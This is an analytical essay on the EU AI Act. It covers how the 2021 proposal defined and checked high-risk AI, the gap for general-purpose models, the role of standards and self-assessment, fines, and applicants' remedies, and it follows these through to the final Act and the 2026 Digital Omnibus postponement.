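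The Commission acknowledged that robust and representative evidence of harm from AI was scarce, partly because nobody was systematically collecting it. Its list of high-risk uses therefore rested largely on judgement. Parliament had suggested a longer list that included electoral campaigns, financial trading and taxation. The Commission left these out mainly because it thought other existing or proposed laws were sufficient.

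The White Paper had suggested defining high-risk AI partly by sector, but the Commission dropped this because even a sensitive sector has harmless uses, such as managing documents in a court. It also considered letting providers judge their own systems against general criteria. It accepted that this might catch risky uses missing from its list, but expected companies to face more uncertainty and higher costs in working out whether the law applied. A fixed list also prevents providers from exempting themselves. The final Act removes some of that protection by letting a provider conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though Annex III lists the use.

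### Adding to the list

Article 7 would let the Commission add uses to Annex III without a new law, subject to a veto by Parliament or the Council. A new use would have to fall within one of the eight areas and be at least as risky as the uses already on the list. The Commission wanted the list to keep up with technology, but it also wanted companies to know roughly where new duties might arise. The EU treaties were another reason to keep additions within the existing areas, since they allow lawmakers to delegate only the non-essential parts of a law, and opening a whole new field to regulation is hard to describe as non-essential.

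The limit mattered for unforeseen uses. The Commission could probably have added insurance pricing to the high-risk list, because one of the eight areas covered essential private services. But a companion chatbot that made lonely people more isolated would not have fitted any of the areas, however harmful it was.

The Council of the EU's November 2021 text filled gaps in the existing high-risk areas by adding AI used for insurance, for the safety of digital infrastructure, and for controlling emissions and pollution. It also deleted crime analytics, the search for hidden patterns in large sets of police data. The Commission's proposal named biometric categorisation in the title of the first area but listed only identification as a use there. Under the proposal, a shop that sorted its customers by apparent ethnicity would therefore only have had to tell them so, although data-protection law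 would still have applied.

### A model without a purpose

The European Commission wrote in the explanatory memorandum that high-risk status depended on a system's intended purpose, in line with product-safety law. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. This approach works well for a lift or a CV-sorting program but badly for a large language model, which can write poems, summarise contracts and assess job applicants without any change to the model.

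Suppose that in 2021 a company sold access to such a model through a programming interface, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. A software company used the interface to build a tool that ranks CVs, and an employer bought the tool. The duties would have fallen as follows:

- **The model company** would have had no duties under the high-risk rules, because it offered the model for no listed use. Recital 60 said that suppliers of pre-trained models "should cooperate, as appropriate" with providers and users. Recitals are not binding, and no article turned this into a duty.
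- **The software company** would have been the provider of a high-risk system. It would have had to meet all the requirements, run a quality management system, carry out the conformity assessment and register the tool in an EU database. Its technical documentation would have had to explain how it had used the pre-trained model.
- **The employer** would have been the user. It would have had to follow the instructions, monitor the tool and keep any logs under its control. If it had reason to think that the tool posed a risk, it would have had to stop using it and inform the provider or distributor.

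The software company would have carried most of the responsibility without controlling the model, the most important part of its product. It could have tested whether the tool ranked women lower than equally qualified men, and adjusted the tool or changed supplier if it did. But it could not have inspected the model's training data or retrained the model without the model company's help.

The result is less clear if the employer skipped the tool and pasted CVs straight into the general model. Article 28 gives a user the provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of a system that is already high-risk, but the general model was not. The employer might still have counted as a provider if writing instructions for the model amounted to developing an AI system for its own use. The proposal does not settle this, so nobody may have owed the provider's duties.

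The rules also gave the model company an incentive to describe its model only in general terms, because advertising it for recruitment would have made the company itself the provider of a high-risk system.

### Who noticed the gap, and what followed

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had raised a version of this problem when they discussed configurable systems and the manipulation bans. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, raised it more directly in its August 2021 submission to the Commission. It wanted the law to account for all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses instead of a few stated purposes. The proposal required providers to consider foreseeable misuse only if their system was already classified as high-risk.

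There was a reasonable case for regulating only uses, because most of the harms the Commission had identified depend on the setting. A biased ranking of job applicants does more damage than a biased sentence in a short story. The company that builds a recruitment tool knows which jobs and applicants it is for, while the developer of a general model cannot test every use its customers might invent. Strict duties for every general model would also have burdened many harmless uses.

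But product-safety law makes the manufacturer responsible because it knows the design and production process in detail. When a CV tool is built on someone else's model, the model's developer has much of that knowledge. Only the developer can correct a fault for all its customers at once. This supports giving the developer some duties, at least to test the model and share information, even if whoever builds the tool must still meet the full high-risk requirements.

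The Commission's draft did not address general-purpose AI, and the Council of the EU at first exempted it explicitly. The Council's text of 29 November 2021 added an Article 52a, under which general-purpose AI had no intended purpose within the meaning of the law, and placing such a system on the market or using it would not in itself trigger any requirements.

The final Act reversed this by adding a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. Their providers must document each model and give companies that build on it the information they need. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those that could affect the EU as a whole. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, though models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The final Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the duties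 with fines.

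## How a high-risk system would be checked, sold and policed

A company that sells employers a tool for ranking job applicants would be the provider of a high-risk system, and each employer that bought it would be a user. Before selling the tool, the company would have to meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 and check that it had met them.

### What the provider would have to build

| Article | Requirement | What it means for the ranking tool |
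|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Look for ways the tool could harm applicants, reduce them, and repeat this for as long as the tool is in use |
| 10 | Data | Use data that represent the people the tool will rank, and examine them for bias |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Record what the tool optimises for, where its data came from and how it performed in tests |
| 12 | Logs | Make the tool record events automatically while it runs |
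| 13 | Information for users | State its purpose, accuracy, known risks and performance for different groups of people |
| 14 | Human oversight | Let a recruiter understand, ignore or reverse a ranking, and stop the tool |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate" level of each, and resist attempts to manipulate the tool |

Under Article 9, the provider must first try to remove a risk through design, then control what it cannot remove, and warn users about the rest. If tests showed that the tool marked people down for gaps in employment, which affects more women than men, the provider could stop the tool from using employment dates. If other details in a CV still revealed the gaps, the provider could routinely compare the results for men and women, and tell employers about any remaining difference. It would have to choose its measures and thresholds before testing,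 so it could not pick whichever measure made the results look best. But the remaining risk only has to be "judged acceptable", and the article does not specify who decides this, so in practice it would usually be the provider.

Article 10 drew criticism for requiring data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", since hardly any large dataset is free of errors. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that recital 44 softens the rule by requiring only that data meet the standard "sufficiently" and in view of the system's purpose. Their reading is reasonable, but a recital cannot replace the words of an article, and breaches of Article 10 carried the highest fines in the proposal. The final Act puts a qualification in the article itself, adding "to the best extent possible".

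Accurate data can still be biased. A tool trained on a complete and correct record of ten years of hiring can learn to prefer men if the employer preferred them. Article 10 would therefore also require providers to examine their data for bias. They may need to know applicants' ethnicity or other sensitive details to do this, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, restricts the use of such data. Article 10(5) would let providers of high-risk systems use it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. As Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted, providers of other systems could not rely on this exception, even though the proposal encouraged them to follow the same requirements voluntarily.

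### What the employer would have to do

The provider's quality management system would have to cover 13 subjects, including incident reporting and managers' responsibilities. The employer would have much less to do. It would have to follow the instructions, monitor the tool, make sure that any data it fed into the tool were relevant, and use the provider's information in any data-protection impact assessment that the GDPR required.

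Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found it strange that the proposal gave users no direct duty of human oversight. An employer had to supervise the tool only as far as the provider's instructions required, which could be very little. The stricter leaked draft required arrangements that let staff reject the system's output without fear of negative consequences, and obliged users to follow them. The published version left the organisation of oversight to the user's discretion. This is a loss, because a recruiter who has 500 applications to review and a manager who questions every departure from the ranking will mostly follow the ranking.

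Some critics thought product-safety law was the wrong model for protecting rights. In *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI*, an August 2021 response to the proposal, Smuha and other legal scholars argued that the proposal failed to treat fundamental rights as claims with a special legal status. Under human-rights law, anyone who interferes with a right has to show that the interference is necessary and proportionate, whereas a provider managing product risks only has to reduce them to a level it considers acceptable.

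The European Commission considered using the product-safety model only for systems that threaten physical safety. For systems that threaten rights, providers would have supplied documentation and information, and users would have had to manage more of the risk. The Commission rejected this option because fundamental-rights law already bound users, while the law had gaps for the companies that design the systems. This is a good reason to put duties on providers, since a rejected job applicant could already sue an employer for discrimination, but no general rule made the developer test for discrimination before selling the tool. It is a weaker reason to keep users' duties light, because a tool that works fairly for one employer may work badly for another with different jobs, applicants or cut-off scores.

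The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency had recommended assessing effects on fundamental rights as a further safeguard. The Commission dropped the idea because users would normally have to carry out a data-protection impact assessment anyway, and it thought that assessment "could be interpreted broadly". This relied on users choosing the broad interpretation. The final Act requires a fundamental-rights impact assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, but not from most private employers.

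### Who would decide what the requirements meant

The proposal's requirements use words such as "appropriate" and "representative", which give an engineer very little guidance. Under Article 40, a provider that followed harmonised standards would be presumed to meet the requirements those standards covered. The Commission planned to request the standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations that the proposal never names. One attraction of standards was that experts could update them more easily than lawmakers could amend a law.

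Providers could interpret the requirements themselves instead of following a standard, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected few to do so, because following a standard is cheaper and safer. They concluded that the standards bodies would arguably do the real rule-making.

Some of those rules would involve moral choices. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 40 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A perfectly accurate tool would shortlist 40% of the men and 30% of the women. That is fair if every qualified person should have the same chance, but unfair if men and women should be shortlisted at the same rate. Prescribing either definition of fairness in a standard would settle a political question.

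Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that consumer groups lack the money and staff to take part in standard-setting, that most groups representing affected people have no experience of it, and that Parliament has no binding veto over the resulting standards. They also saw a constitutional risk, because EU case law limits the Commission's power to delegate rule-making to private bodies, and a court could find that delegating standards on fundamental rights exceeds those limits.

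The proposal contained two safeguards. Article 41 would let the Commission write "common specifications" itself if standards were missing or inadequate, or if a specific concern about rights arose. Article 67 would let authorities act against a system that complied with the law but still posed a risk. Neither fully resolves the objection. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw no sign that the Commission wanted to use common specifications, and Article 67 would help only after a system was on the market.

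### Who would check the system

Article 43 assigned the conformity assessment to different bodies depending on the type of system.

| System | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Most Annex III systems, including the ranking tool | The provider |
| Remote biometric identification, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
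| Remote biometric identification in other cases | A notified body |
| AI in medical devices, machinery, toys and similar products | Whoever checks the product under its own safety law, normally a notified body |
| Credit scoring by banks | The bank, as part of its existing financial supervision |

If police, immigration or asylum authorities were going to use a biometric system that needed an outside check, a public market surveillance authority would do the check instead of a notified body.

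The ranking tool's provider would check that its quality management system met Article 17, that the technical documentation showed compliance with the requirements, and that the actual design process and its plans for monitoring the tool after sale matched the documentation. No outsider would have to read the documentation. A notified body, by contrast, would get full access to the training and test data and could run its own tests and, where necessary, inspect the source code. Its certificates would last at most five years.

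The European Commission said it relied on self-assessment mainly because professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with risks to rights, and because expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. It described the arrangement as suitable for "an initial phase", and Article 43(6) would let it require outside checks for other Annex III systems once notified bodies had enough capacity.

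The shortage of auditors was a good reason to start by letting most providers of Annex III systems check their own work, but the proposal did little to end that shortage. Biometric systems were the only Annex III systems that notified bodies would check, and even their providers could avoid an outside check once standards existed. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore thought that notified bodies specific to the AI Act might never be needed. Auditors would gain some experience from medical devices and other products, but little from systems that judge job applicants or benefit claims.

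The Commission also overstated public support for self-assessment. In its explanatory memorandum, it said that more than half of respondents with a view on enforcement favoured self-assessment before sale combined with enforcement afterwards. The impact assessment reported that 62% wanted checks both before and after sale, but not that they wanted providers to do the first check. When respondents considered the types of advance check separately, 28% supported outside assessment and 21% supported self-assessment.

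### Why cars and aircraft were different

The Commission could add the AI requirements to the existing check for medical devices, which already followed the New Legislative Framework. The older laws on cars, aircraft, trains and ships give public authorities a larger role, and a second conformity assessment under the AI Act would have interfered with their procedures.

The proposal left the AI requirements for vehicles to future technical rules under the vehicle laws. Only Article 84, on reviewing the Act, would apply directly. A carmaker's braking software would face no new AI duties until the Commission adopted those technical rules. This avoided duplicate approvals, but it did not settle when the AI rules for vehicles would arrive or how strict they would be.

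### From the CE mark to a fine

After a successful assessment, the ranking tool's provider would sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and enter the tool in a public EU database. The entry would include the provider's name, the tool's purpose, the countries where it was on sale and the instructions for use. It would not list the employers that used the tool, so applicants could not learn from it whether the tool had ranked them.

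A substantial modification, such as adapting the tool to decide promotions, would require a new assessment. A system that kept learning after sale would not need one for changes the provider had described and assessed in advance. The Commission compared this to a 2019 proposal by the US Food and Drug Administration for medical software.

The provider would have to keep collecting data on the tool's performance. It would also have to report serious incidents, and malfunctions that breached laws protecting fundamental rights, within 15 days of becoming aware of them. Discrimination might not always count as a "malfunction", because a tool that ranks women lower after accurately learning an employer's past preferences may be working as its developer designed it.

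Market surveillance authorities could demand the training data and, if necessary, the source code. Equality bodies and others that enforce rights law could request documents and ask for tests. If a system broke the rules, the market surveillance authority would order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. If a member state banned the system, other member states would have three months to object, and the Commission would settle any dispute.

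Article 71 set three maximum fines. For companies, the higher of the two amounts applied:

- €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover for using a banned practice or breaching the data requirements of Article 10;
- €20 million or 4% for breaching any other duty;
- €10 million or 2% for giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

A provider with a turnover of €1 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million for poor training data, but only €40 million for making human oversight impossible. It is hard to see why the data requirements deserved the same maximum as the bans. The final Act raises the maximum for banned practices to €35 million or 7% of turnover, and lowers the maximum for most other breaches, including breaches of the data requirements in Article 10, to €15 million or 3%. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the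 lower of the two amounts.

### What a rejected applicant could do

The proposal gave the applicant no right to an explanation or to have an authority decide a complaint. Authorities could follow up complaints under existing market-surveillance law, but the proposal mentioned complainants only in Article 72, on fines for EU institutions. Smuha and colleagues counted weak enforcement of individual rights among the proposal's main failings.

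The Commission answered that documentation, logs and strong supervision would make existing remedies easier to use. Such records would help a job applicant who sued for discrimination, if a court or equality body could obtain them, but the applicant would first have to suspect that an AI tool had played a part. The Commission also pointed out that the GDPR already required organisations to tell people about fully automated decisions. That requirement does not clearly cover a ranking that a recruiter looks at before rejecting applicants.

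This was one of the proposal's clearest gaps, and the final Act fills much of it. Employers must tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Anyone who believes the law has been broken can complain to a market surveillance authority. People can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, if they think the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

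### Could a country protect applicants better?

Under maximum harmonisation, a national parliament might have been unable to require employers to get staff representatives' agreement before using ranking tools. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius explained that member states would have to set aside conflicting national rules and accept compliant products on their markets. How far this went would depend on which matters the courts thought the EU law had fully regulated.

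The Commission intended the law to protect systems outside the high-risk category from diverging national rules, and its impact assessment described them as "shielded". The single-market argument for uniform rules is stronger for technical design than for the workplace, where countries have long had different rules on how employers may treat staff. The final Act reflects this distinction by letting member states keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers.

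### Late standards and later deadlines

The Commission assumed in April 2021 that "a large set of relevant harmonised standards" could be ready within three to four years, between April 2024 and April 2025, in time for the law to apply. The final Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of the duties for Annex III systems, which gave the standards bodies at least another 16 months. Even so, the standards were still missing in November 2025, and companies were still worried in mid-2026 about the lack of sufficient standards and technical guidelines, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*.

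The EU therefore postponed the duties. The Council adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI on 29 June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, as the law firm Garrigues reported. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to standards and guidelines before the requirements applied, according to *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* by Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body.

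| High-risk systems | Start date in the final Act | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the first row includes AI used in employment. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations, says the adopted text sets fixed dates, unlike the Commission's proposal. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but the dates will not move if the standards are late again. The provider of a ranking tool would then have to work out for itself what level of accuracy is "appropriate" and certify that its tool had reached it.
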